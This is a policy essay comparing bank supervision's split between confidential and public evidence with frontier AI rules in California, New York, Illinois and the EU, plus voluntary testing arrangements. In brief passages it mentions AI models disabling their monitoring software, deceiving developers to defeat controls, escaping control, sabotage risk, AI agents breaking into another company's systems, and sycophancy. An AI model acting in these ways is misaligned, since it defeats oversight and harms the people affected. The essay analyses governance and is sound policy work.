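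The 2019 draft estimated that regulators were five times as likely to issue an order under the public regime. That figure is doubtful because secret orders are missing from the data for the earlier period, and each missing order inflates the apparent rise. The finding that orders became more likely is easier to believe than the estimate of how much.

Regulators also changed their grounds for issuing orders. The Kleymenova and Tomy draft compares a bank with many bad loans and other non-performing assets (at the 75th percentile) with one that had few (at the 25th). The first bank was 1.27 times as likely as the second to receive an order when orders were secret, and 1.81 times as likely when they were published. Capital made almost no difference before 1989, but afterwards a bank at the 75th percentile of capital was 0.55 times as likely to receive an order as one at the 25th.

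A bank's capital and bad loans appear in its public returns, so a regulator that relies on them can defend its order in public. But it may be making less use of what only an examiner can see, such as a chief executive who ignores her risk managers. If so, investors learn less from the published order than they could have. The shift toward public data would also fit Prescott's fear that banks confide less in a supervisor that publishes. Researchers will struggle to tell whether supervisors are using less confidential information or receiving less of it, because nobody can count the problems that a bank did not mention.

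The orders became longer, more complex and more formulaic. Supervisors have reason to use standard wording in a document that a bank's creditors and a judge may read, but such wording tells an outsider less about what is wrong with that particular bank.

A formal order is also a last resort, and regulators have several less public tools. CAMELS ratings stayed secret throughout, so the American evidence does not rule out that examiners gave lenient ratings when they were unsure. It also does not rule out that regulators converted informal agreements, which remain private, into formal orders once orders were disclosed.

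Beyer and Dautović's checks offer a little European evidence on whether disclosure makes supervisors more lenient. Some banks published their P2Rs and others did not. After adjusting for fixed differences between banks and for conditions in each country, they found that the P2R was 0.05 points higher when a bank disclosed, a difference that could be due to chance. The margin of error rules out a reduction of much more than 0.05 points. Overall supervisory scores were no more lenient either. This evidence is reassuring but limited, because the ECB ran one review for all its banks and may not have thought much about which of them would publish. Every add-on is now public, so there is no longer an undisclosed group for comparison.

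American banks seem to have improved after a public order. According to the 2019 draft, they raised their capital ratios by 0.4 points and their asset quality by 0.7 points relative to banks under secret orders. These changes are modest, about 12% and 20% of a standard deviation, which measures how widely banks differ.

Some of the gain in capital ratios may be arithmetic. If a bank has capital of 5 and assets of 100, depositors might withdraw 5.9% of assets, the top of Kleymenova and Tomy's estimated range. If the bank sells assets to pay them, its capital ratio rises from 5% to 5.3% (5 out of 94.1), even though it has raised no capital and retained no profit. This would help explain how banks could report better ratios and still fail sooner.

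In the euro area, disclosing a bank's P2R was associated with no detectable change in its CET1 ratio, but the estimate is so imprecise that it is consistent with a rise or fall of a whole percentage point. The firmest finding on behaviour is therefore that supervisors acted earlier and more often when outsiders could see their orders.

### Who uses the published figures

Publishing a figure can discipline a bank only if somebody looks at it. Calver and Owladi (2017), in the Bank of England article *Pillar 3 disclosures*, therefore distinguish disclosure from transparency. A bank discloses by publishing information, but it becomes transparent only when the market can rely on the information, interpret it and use it.

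Calver and Owladi counted the pages in the Pillar 3 reports of the six largest British banks and building societies. The reports grew steadily longer between 2008 and 2016, and by the end the longest ran to well over 100 pages. Lengths varied greatly between banks, which suggests that they were still presenting similar information in different ways. The comparison is rough because a bank may put some disclosures in other documents and refer readers to them.

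More disclosure may even make relevant information harder to find. A task force of investors, analysts, banks, rating agencies and auditors made this complaint in 2012 about the volume of disjointed disclosures. It drew up 32 recommendations, and banks graded themselves on how well they had followed them. When the task force's group of users checked the grades in 2015, it found that banks had done less than they claimed, particularly on credit risk. So some people did read the documents closely, but a group set up to do so is hardly typical of investors.

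Calver and Owladi give another reason why creditors may not read a bank's report, whatever its length. Those who expect the government to save the bank or guarantee their deposits have less reason to study its risks.

Even a diligent reader of a bank's public documents sees much less than its supervisor. Calver and Owladi, researchers at the Bank of England, compared British banks' private returns with their public documents, template by template. About two-thirds of the financial templates overlapped substantially with the annual report, though the public version often had less detail. But much of what the capital returns contained appeared nowhere in the Pillar 3 reports. The researchers thought some of the unpublished information should stay private, such as details of large exposures or a bank's temporary use of central-bank support.

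Page counts are a poor guide to whether disclosures are used, so it helps to look for signs of attention in market prices. Witte's *Capital requirements in Pillar 1 or Pillar 2* studies an unusually clean test case, in which the Swedish supervisor moved a capital requirement from one pillar to the other without changing how much capital banks had to hold.

Swedish borrowers had rarely defaulted on their mortgages since the 1990s, so the largest banks' own models gave those loans risk weights of only about 5%. The supervisor considered this too low. From 2013 it made the banks hold capital as if the weight were at least 15%, and from 2014 at least 25%. The extra requirement was a Pillar 2 add-on, so it did not change the banks' risk-weighted assets or their published capital ratios.

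In October 2018 Nordea moved its headquarters from Sweden to Finland and came under ECB supervision. The ECB sets one overall Pillar 2 requirement for each bank and could not adopt one Swedish component separately, so the Swedish supervisor turned the floor into a Pillar 1 rule. Risk-weighted assets jumped and capital ratios fell, while the Pillar 2 add-on shrank to match.

A hypothetical bank with figures close to the Swedish average shows the effect. It has CET1 of €21.5 billion and must hold €17 billion.

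| | Floor in Pillar 2 | Floor in Pillar 1 |
|---|---|---|
| CET1 capital | €21.5 billion | €21.5 billion |
| Risk-weighted assets | €100 billion | €130 billion |
| CET1 ratio | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Required CET1 | €17 billion (17% of risk-weighted assets) | €17 billion (13.1% of risk-weighted assets) |
| Headroom | €4.5 billion | €4.5 billion |

The change left the bank just as safe as before. The supervisor had explained it in advance and had published each bank's Pillar 2 requirements, broken down by risk, every quarter since 2014, so an investor who followed the figures had no reason to react.

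Investors did react to the change. Witte compared the prices of credit default swaps, which insure a lender against a borrower's default, for Nordea and three other large Swedish banks with those for 17 European banks between 2014 and 2019. In the first quarter after the change, the price for the Swedish banks' ordinary senior debt rose by about 9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), or about $9,000 a year to insure $10 million. For subordinated debt, which takes losses earlier, the price rose by 25 to 43 basis points, depending on how many quarters Witte included. These rises were large for a relabelling, given that prices after the change averaged about 36 basis points for senior debt and 114 for subordinated debt.

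Some investors may have seen through it. Witte's estimates for the whole sample imply that a five-point fall in the CET1 ratio should raise the price of insuring senior debt by at least 15 basis points, well above the actual rise. Alternatively, the rise may have been small because losing a point of capital matters less when a bank has plenty, as the Swedish banks did.

The result is based on four banks. The rise for senior debt is statistically significant in only three of the five periods Witte tried, and is close to zero in one. The results for subordinated debt are stronger, with a significant rise in all five periods. A money-laundering scandal centred on Danske Bank was unsettling Nordic banks at the time. Witte controlled for it, but it is hard to separate one cause from another with only four banks.

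If Witte is right, markets paid more attention to the headline ratio than to an add-on that had been public for four years. Witte suggests this may be because financial data companies supply capital ratios more fully and more often than Pillar 2 requirements, whose methods also vary from country to country. Some investors may also have mistakenly thought that Pillar 1 requirements constrain a bank more than Pillar 2 requirements do.

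This seems to conflict with the European studies, in which investors did respond to the add-on. The findings could both be true if bond investors notice a bank's add-on when it first becomes public, especially if it contradicts the credit rating, but otherwise judge the bank by its CET1 ratio.

The American orders also seem to have reached depositors indirectly, through the press. The FDIC's orders averaged 645 words and, by a standard readability formula, required more than 17 years of education to understand, so few depositors had probably read one. Kleymenova and Tomy found that deposits fell more when an order had received more press coverage.

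## How frontier AI rules already divide confidential from public evidence

Researchers could study how disclosure affected banks because lawmakers changed the division between confidential and public evidence on known dates. Oversight of frontier AI is too new for such studies, but it already divides evidence in several ways, and no single rule defines the division. The European Union and three American states require developers to send some evidence to officials in confidence and to publish other evidence, and companies have made voluntary arrangements that do something similar.

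California acted first. Its governor announced on 29 September 2025 that he had signed SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (Governor of California, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final wording is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which goes further than the other two laws by requiring an annual outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

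The New York and Illinois acts put their heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer", a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Both acts concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. California uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

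### What developers must publish

Under all three laws, a large developer must publish a safety framework that sets out which model capabilities call for which safeguards. The framework must cover, among other things, the developer's capability thresholds, how it decides whether to release a model, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. In New York and Illinois, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

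The second public document is a transparency report, due when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must disclose basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can put all this in a system card, the document that companies already tend to publish with a new model.

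New York's lawmakers justified these duties much as the Basel Committee justifies Pillar 3. In the findings that open the New York State Senate bill, they complain that not all developers publish consistent and sufficient information, and they call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures". But they standardised only the list of topics. Every bank calculates the CET1 ratio in its KM1 template by the same rules, whereas each developer chooses its own tests, thresholds and way of summarising the results. If two developers each report that their model "did not reach" a biological-weapons threshold, a reader can't tell which model is more capable without comparing the thresholds, and perhaps not even then. Illinois requires the summaries in a machine-readable format, which makes them easier for researchers to collect but doesn't make them comparable.

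The New York and California frameworks differ slightly in wording, though Morrison Foerster describes them as identical. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's enforcers could use that difference against a developer's vague framework, but a developer will probably write one document for all three states and make it detailed enough for New York.

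California's rules have applied since January 2026. The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its duties to publish a framework and commission an audit do not begin until 2028.

### What only officials receive

A developer has to publish a transparency report only when it "deploys" a model, which means making the model available to someone outside the company for a purpose other than evaluation. A company can therefore finish a powerful model and use it in its own research for months without having to publish a report on it.

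Officials get some information about that period. New York and Illinois require a large developer to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months unless the developer arranges another reasonable schedule. California requires an equivalent summary, which goes to its Office of Emergency Services. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) explains that internal use matters because developers often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 were mostly copies of an unreleased research model.

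Suppose a developer finds that an unreleased model sometimes disables the software that monitors it, and the developer's staff judge the catastrophic risk to be low but real. In New York, the developer's next quarterly filing should summarise that assessment. The public may learn of the result if the developer releases the model and describes the result in the transparency report. If the developer never releases the model, it need not publish anything about the result.

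The other confidential channel is for critical safety incidents. These include actual harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries after a theft of model weights or a loss of control, and a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. A developer has 72 hours to report in New York and Illinois and 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, New York and Illinois cut the deadline to 24 hours, and the report must go to an appropriate authority, such as the police.

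Both states exempt these filings from their public-records laws, as the federal government exempts bank examination reports. The exemption in Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers incident reports, internal-use assessments, unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers that the state holds. It also covers "any covered employee report made under Section 30", but the whistleblower protections are in Section 20. Section 30 is a general clause about other legal duties. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature meant it, but an employee deciding whether to report in confidence might not want to rely on a court to do so.

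The whistleblower protections also favour private reporting. An Illinois developer may not retaliate against a safety employee who reports a serious concern to the state, a federal authority or a suitable manager. The section does not list journalists or the public, although other laws may protect disclosures to them.

State officials may pass what they receive to other authorities. The RAISE Act gives New York's office wide discretion over which government bodies receive incident reports and internal-use summaries, and exempts anything the office shares from New York's records law. Unlike Core Principle 3 for bank supervisors, the act does not require the office to check first that the recipient will keep the information confidential. A recipient in another state would be subject to that state's records law, which New York cannot change. Narayan suggests using a secure platform that financial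 regulators already have.

The public sees these filings only through annual reports, in which each state must anonymise and aggregate the information about incidents. California's reports are due from 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. New York's are due from 2028 and Illinois' from 2029.

Anonymity will be hard to keep in such a small industry. New York and Illinois will each publish a list of registered large developers. If a list has eight names and the annual report mentions one incident, readers will suspect whichever company has had bad press, and they may be wrong. The ECB's 2020 statement about two unnamed banks raised a milder version of this problem.

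### Who decides on redactions

In all three states the developer decides what to black out, and no official has to approve a redaction before publication. New York and Illinois permit redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. California's grounds are similar, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

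A developer that redacts a published document must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the concern behind the redaction permits, and keep the original text for five years. California's act contains the same duty, which the later states copied. This resembles the Basel rule on omissions, except that the state laws do not require the developer to publish more general information on the same subject.

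A developer might write in a redaction notice, "We removed two paragraphs on how we tested the model's ability to design toxins, because the details could help an attacker." A reader would learn the subject of the paragraphs and the reason for removing them, but not whether the results were good or bad, because the developer could honestly use the same notice in either case.

The duty also applies only to documents that already exist. The two acts call for "summaries" of risk assessments, and a developer that writes a short summary has nothing to redact, so it need not declare that it left out a worrying test. The main protection against such omissions is a separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

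Unlike bank examiners, officials in New York and Illinois may see no more than the public does. Both states' acts let the developer keep the unredacted framework and transparency report, and neither gives the state an express right to inspect them. The attorney general could presumably obtain them in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect a problem in the redacted text.

### The Illinois audit

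The Illinois audit partly fills this gap. From 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a large developer must hire an independent third party each year to check its compliance with the transparency rules. The auditor has access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

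The auditor must then write a report that says, among other things:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- how it departed from the rules in any material respect, why, and what it should change
- how good its internal controls are, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
- what the auditor read and how it reached its conclusions

The developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. In this respect the Illinois rule is more open than bank supervision in the United States, the euro area or the United Kingdom, where examination reports stay confidential.

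It is also stranger, because the developer sends the state the redacted copy too, and officials who ask to see the report are entitled only to a redacted version. The records exemption mentions unredacted reports "in the possession of" the state, so the drafters evidently expected officials to hold some, but the act doesn't say how they would get them. The only outsider with a clear right to the full evidence is the auditor, whom the developer chooses.

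The developer can also require the auditor to read that evidence on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. American bank examiners now accept similar limits for highly sensitive documents, but they can still keep a copy if they need one. If an Illinois auditor's client forbids copies, the auditor will have to defend its conclusions later from memory and any notes it was allowed to take.

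The audit's most important limit is that it checks whether a developer has complied with the transparency rules, which include following its own framework. A developer that exactly follows a weak framework should therefore pass. The part on internal controls might reveal more, since an auditor could report that the head of safety has no power to delay a release. But nobody has to judge whether the model is safe enough, which is closer to the question a bank examiner asks about a bank.

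### The European Union sends the full report to the regulator

The European arrangement looks more like bank regulation. The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as having "systemic risk". They must assess and reduce these risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a developer can meet these duties.

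Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a developer sends the AI Office its safety framework and a full report on each model, with the results of its risk assessment and the reasons it considers the risk acceptable. The developer publishes only summaries of these documents, and only if, and as far as, publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may leave out whatever would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A published summary of a model report should still describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards in general terms.

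The measure on publication does not require a developer to mark or explain what it has removed, so European readers are less likely than American readers to know that a passage is missing. The European regulator, however, is more likely than an American one to have read that passage. A developer that operates in both places may publish one document that satisfies California's rule, and European readers would then benefit from that rule too.

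Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, to protect trade secrets, source code, inspections, investigations, and public and national security. The Article is narrower than the American rules for banks in one respect, because it refers to information that officials "obtain" and not to what they write themselves. The AI Office could argue that its own conclusion about a model falls outside Article 78 if it can state the conclusion without revealing what a developer told it.

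The Act requires one official finding to be public, namely which models have systemic risk. The Commission must publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of confidential business information. A listing shows that a model is powerful enough to be subject to the extra duties, but not whether its developer has met them.

### Voluntary arrangements

Companies published system cards before any law required them, and the cards often contain far more than the new laws require. Since February 2026, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has also provided for periodic risk reports, which the company can redact before publication. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had already reviewed one such report in 2025, on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. With Anthropic's consent, METR drew on some private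 evidence and published its own opinion.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models that developers give it voluntarily. In 2024 it said it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game its tests, and would publish selected results without proprietary or security-sensitive information. That May it published results for five models, identified only by colours. By the end of the year it had published joint reports with its American counterpart on two named models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, moving from anonymous to named results faster than most bank supervisors did. The institute is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe. Readers get findings on particular abilities, such as how well a model can find software flaws, and have to judge the risk themselves.

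This dependence on consent weakens the evidence, and publishing the evidence can't fix that. A developer that dislikes the institute's last report can give it less time with the next model. Prescott's worry about candour applies more strongly here, because a voluntary tester, unlike a bank supervisor, cannot demand anything.

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with standing access to its staff, systems and models, and OpenAI promised to match it. Such an evaluator could see a problem develop over months, as a resident bank examiner can, whereas a pre-release tester sees one model for a few weeks. What the public learns will depend on the evaluator's contract, especially on whether the evaluator may publish without the developer's approval, whether it may say that the developer removed something, and what it may say if it resigns or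 loses access. An evaluator with excellent access but no right to publish would inform the developer but perhaps no one else.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and that it provides for internal controls and an external auditor. A signatory that keeps its auditor's findings to itself breaks no law. Because the accord is voluntary, it is also unlikely to replace the Illinois audit. Illinois lets a developer comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only one that requires audits and incident reports at least substantially equivalent to the state's own.

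Governments also receive evidence without written terms. On 7 April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of five large American banks to warn them about Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had decided not to release the model generally because tests showed it could find software vulnerabilities on an unprecedented scale. Anthropic had already briefed senior officials privately. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, an essay by Ovais Rehman Shah in the Yale Journal on Regulation, reports that the meeting with the banks produced no rules, written record or public statement.

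Anthropic announced its restricted-access programme for the model the same day, so the model's existence was public, but the two officials gave the banks their assessment of it in private. Shah argues that this leaves the banks in an awkward legal position. If one of them later suffers a cyberattack, its shareholders may ask whether the board acted on the warning, and nobody will be able to establish what the warning was. He proposes a written summary that the regulators would keep confidential under the privilege that protects bank examinations. That privilege would then cover evidence about an AI developer that no bank supervisor oversees.

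### The regimes side by side

The table compares these arrangements with bank supervision. "Verdict" means an official conclusion about one firm or its model.

| Regime | What an authority receives in confidence | What the public sees | Who redacts the public version | Must an omission be declared? | Does an authority publish a verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Framework, full model reports, serious incidents | Summaries where necessary; list of systemic-risk models | Developer | No | Only that a model has systemic risk |
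| California | Internal-use summaries, incident reports | Framework, transparency reports, anonymised incident totals | Developer | Yes, as far as safe | No provision for one |
| New York | Internal-use summaries, incident reports | As in California | Developer | Yes, as far as safe | No provision for one |
| Illinois | Internal-use summaries, incident reports | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | Developer | Yes, as far as safe | No, but a private auditor's verdict is public |
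| UK AI Security Institute | Model access and test results | Selected results | The institute | No legal duty | Findings, but no certificate of safety |
| Company risk reports | Nothing, unless a law requires it | Report with redactions | Developer | Only where a law or the company's policy says so | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing automatically; access goes to the evaluator | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | No |
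| White House accord | No legal duty | No legal duty | Not enforceable | No legal duty | No legal duty |
| Euro-area banks | Returns, internal assessments, inspection findings | Pillar 3 reports, stress-test results | Bank, for Pillar 3 | Yes | The add-on, but not guidance or ratings |
| American banks | Internal assessments, examination findings | Call reports, Pillar 3 reports at large banks, stress-test results | Bank, for Pillar 3 | Yes | Final orders and stress capital buffers, but not ratings |

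The public documents have fairly close equivalents in banking. A transparency report serves the same purpose as a Pillar 3 report, though its contents are less uniform. A quarterly internal-use summary resembles a short version of a bank's internal capital assessment, since in both the firm tells an official about the risks it has identified. New York's and Illinois' acts require officials to review incident reports, but they set out no examination of the internal-use summaries comparable to the Pillar 2 review of a bank's assessment.

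New York has begun hiring the staff it would need. Its new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and so has long experience keeping supervisory information confidential. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, the governor announced DIGIT's first full-time hire in September 2026, with more to follow.

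The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that by late November, DIGIT had opened a registration portal for developers and the state's attorney general had announced an AI enforcement unit. The governor also launched a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review safety frameworks. The Paypers reports that the centre has $55 million in backing. The RAISE Act doesn't mention the centre or give it a right to test unreleased models, so its access may depend on developers' goodwill, as the British institute's does.

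DIGIT can also change which evidence is confidential and which is public, as the ECB did with the add-on. Under the New York State Senate bill, it may consider adding reporting or publication requirements by regulation, including for information about incidents after they happen.

### Whether any regime has an add-on

A counterpart to the add-on would be a binding requirement that officials set for one developer after a confidential review. None of the three state laws gives officials this power. Officials can't respond to an alarming internal-use summary by ordering the developer to run extra tests, tighten its security or delay a release. New York can add requirements, but only through rules about reporting and publication.

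The states do impose a binding requirement, but each developer writes its own. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty in New York or Illinois. Suppose one developer promises to have outsiders test every model before its staff use it, and another promises only to consider outside testing. If both skip the test, only the first has broken the law. That developer can avoid another violation by weakening its promise and publishing a justification within 30 days. Banks set their own capital targets too, but a supervisor who finds a target too low can impose a higher one.

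The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer counts as large if its revenue exceeds $500 million, and the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of that threshold. The maximum for each later violation is $3 million. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. A lawsuit would normally be public, so these states may end up with something like the published orders of American bank regulators, although a penalty punishes a past breach and doesn't set a new requirement.

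Illinois' auditor is closer to the non-binding guidance that European banks receive. It reviews one developer's confidential records and may recommend changes, which the developer is free to ignore. Unlike that guidance, the recommendations must be published with the audit report, unless the developer has grounds to redact them. Publicity may put some pressure on a developer that ignores its auditor. But the recommendations concern compliance with the transparency rules, not whether the developer's safeguards are strong enough.

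The EU has the nearest counterpart. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from a developer and evaluate its model, if necessary through independent experts and with access to source code. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer to adopt safeguards. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before making a request, it may open a dialogue with the developer, and if the developer then offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. A developer that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers date only from August 2026.

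A requirement made in this way would apply to one developer, rest on confidential evidence and carry a penalty. It would differ from a bank's add-on mainly in how often officials used it. Officials need a serious concern before they can ask for safeguards under Article 93, so the power resembles an enforcement order more than the routine review behind an add-on. Because such decisions would be rare, the existence of one would itself be news, whereas the existence of an add-on reveals little when every bank routinely has one. Article 93 does not require officials to publish the decision or to keep it secret.

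## Whether frontier AI oversight should copy the Basel division

Several writers on AI oversight have proposed rules about who should see which evidence. Their rules are broader than those in existing laws, and some borrow openly from banking. The writers mostly accept that some evidence should stay private. They disagree about whether governments should build confidential supervision or public disclosure first, and about whether the reasons for dividing evidence at banks also apply to companies that train AI models.

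### Supervision first

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills takes bank supervision as a model because supervisors have access to private information and can use discretion. Wills would have legislators forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Officials would then receive regular reports, request more information when something worried them, and observe internal meetings. At first they might only spread good safety practice from one developer to another. If they later found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

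One reason to give officials this much discretion is that a company can prepare for a standard report. If a developer must publish the same five test results every quarter, it can put its effort into those five, and the report won't cover dangers that nobody had thought of when officials designed it. Preparing for an official who may ask about anything is much harder. Officials would also see how developers use unreleased models, which Wills counts as a major advantage.

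The longer article behind Wills's essay, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, recommends supervision only where no other kind of regulation could achieve the aim, supervision could, and the aim matters more than the risk of giving officials so much discretion. Wills thinks frontier AI meets these conditions, but it is hard to be sure yet that nothing else would work, since the Illinois audits, for example, do not begin until 2028.

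Secrecy may make companies more candid with supervisors, but it also makes supervisors harder for outsiders to monitor. Wills worries that supervisors will defer too much to the companies they oversee, a problem known as regulatory capture, and thinks the danger is acute where companies can pay far more than governments. Supervisors might also use their discretion arbitrarily, and hackers might target the information supervisors collect. Wills's remedies are careful design, good hiring and strong information security.

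Standard precautions against capture in banking include rotating examiners between firms, making them wait before taking a job at one, and examining the same question at several firms at once, so that an unusually lenient team stands out. But all of these work inside the agency, and the Federal Reserve's internal checks seem to have missed its supervisors' slow response at Silicon Valley Bank. Wills's essay does not propose publishing what supervisors find. Without publication, outsiders would have to take the agency's word that the companies had not captured it.

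### Publication first

Events in the United States in the summer of 2026 strengthened the case for openness. In June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, directing a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for giving the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the White House has since said it will keep the framework secret. Officials also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, to stop publishing its assessments.

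Participation is formally voluntary for developers, and an executive order cannot create new penalties by itself. But the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. About 100 organisations had approved access, and nobody published the criteria for choosing them. *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter essay with a disclaimer that it does not represent OpenAI's views, describes the programme as a de facto licensing regime.

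De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable and that the government should classify some technical findings, but she objects to the procedure. She wants the government to publish what makes a model subject to review, how long a review can last, who may use a restricted model, and how a developer can appeal. A review would end in one of a few set ways, such as release, release with conditions, or a delay of limited length. If time ran out, the developer could go ahead unless officials invoked a specific legal power. The public would get yearly figures on the number, length and results of reviews, and prompt notice whenever a review led to a restriction. De Mooy cites export controls as a precedent, because the government published thresholds such as encryption key length while keeping its assessment methods classified.

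These demands are modest by the standards of American banking, where supervisors already publish their criteria and final orders. Frontier AI oversight could therefore combine De Mooy's version of openness with Wills's version of supervision.

A more radical reason to publish first is that officials may be unable to use what they receive in private. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed American framework that would require CAISI to test frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests overran a deadline. The rule would therefore bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to finish testing on time. AEI's *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* also questions whether the federal government yet has the expertise to evaluate frontier models quickly enough.

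Publishing evidence can get it to someone with the time to read it, when it might help nobody if it went only to an overstretched office. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* cites an update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o too eager to please its users. OpenAI's tests missed the problem, and outside experts might have spotted it. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) write that the public knows about the AI hacking incidents of July 2026 only because the companies chose to disclose them.

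A weakness of relying on publication is that the developer usually writes the document. Ezell and Bucknall warn in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* that developers often control the production and sharing of evidence about risk and may have reasons to conceal or distort it. They draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries. Some bills let developers redact trade secrets, and Lawfare points out that the redacted passages may be the ones that matter for safety. A broad trade-secret exemption might also make it easier for a developer to argue later that a stricter disclosure rule had unconstitutionally taken its property.

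Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that disclosure works against ordinary commercial secrecy but fails against the strongest kinds of opacity, which appear as AI systems become much more capable than their overseers. For example, a developer that doesn't understand why its model behaves as it does can't publish an explanation. The objection is sound, but it applies almost as strongly to supervision, because the developer can't give an examiner an explanation either.

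### A declared split

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing the supervisor everything and the public a summary, and telling the public what the summary leaves out. A developer would keep a record of every important decision, such as releasing a model or letting AI agents run. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and why, who decided, whether anyone could still reverse the decision, and what happened afterwards.

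The supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would get a summary saying that the record existed, who made the decision, whether anyone had challenged it, and how it turned out. The names of objectors would stay confidential so that junior staff could object without fear of punishment. If the summary left out anything else, the supervisor would disclose the omission, the reason for it, and the date the secrecy would end.

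For example, a developer might release a model despite an engineer's written warning. The public summary could state that the head of research approved the release on 3 March and overrode one objection. It could add that the details will stay confidential for 12 months because they describe a security flaw the company is still fixing. Readers would then know that someone inside the company had objected and whom to ask about it, unlike readers of a redaction notice under the American state laws.

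Rosenbacke and colleagues go further than the Basel rule on omissions by adding a time limit and giving the job of reporting to the supervisor, who has less reason than the developer to choose a flattering description. They concede that a governance record can reveal weaknesses and that people will argue over where to draw the line. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

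*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing evidence by who should receive it. Details of how developers train their models would go only to governments. Information about risk assessments, incidents, dangerous capabilities and safeguards would also go to other developers and to independent experts in fields such as biosecurity. Developers would receive these reports only if they contributed their own, and the copies sent to developers and experts could omit the name of the company concerned.

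Basel has no equivalent of this middle group. A supervisor that finds a weakness in one bank's controls does not normally send the finding to its competitors. The case for sharing such findings is stronger in AI, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on another's. But sorting the evidence would be difficult. Kolt and colleagues admit that a training technique can be both a commercial secret and a safety measure, and that readers may be able to guess which company an anonymous report describes.

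Kolt did this work at Google DeepMind, and the proposal takes care to protect developers' secrets and reputations. It does not include the general public among the recipients of the information. Two years later, co-author Gillian Hadfield and Freedman complained in an article that the public has no way of knowing what companies leave out.

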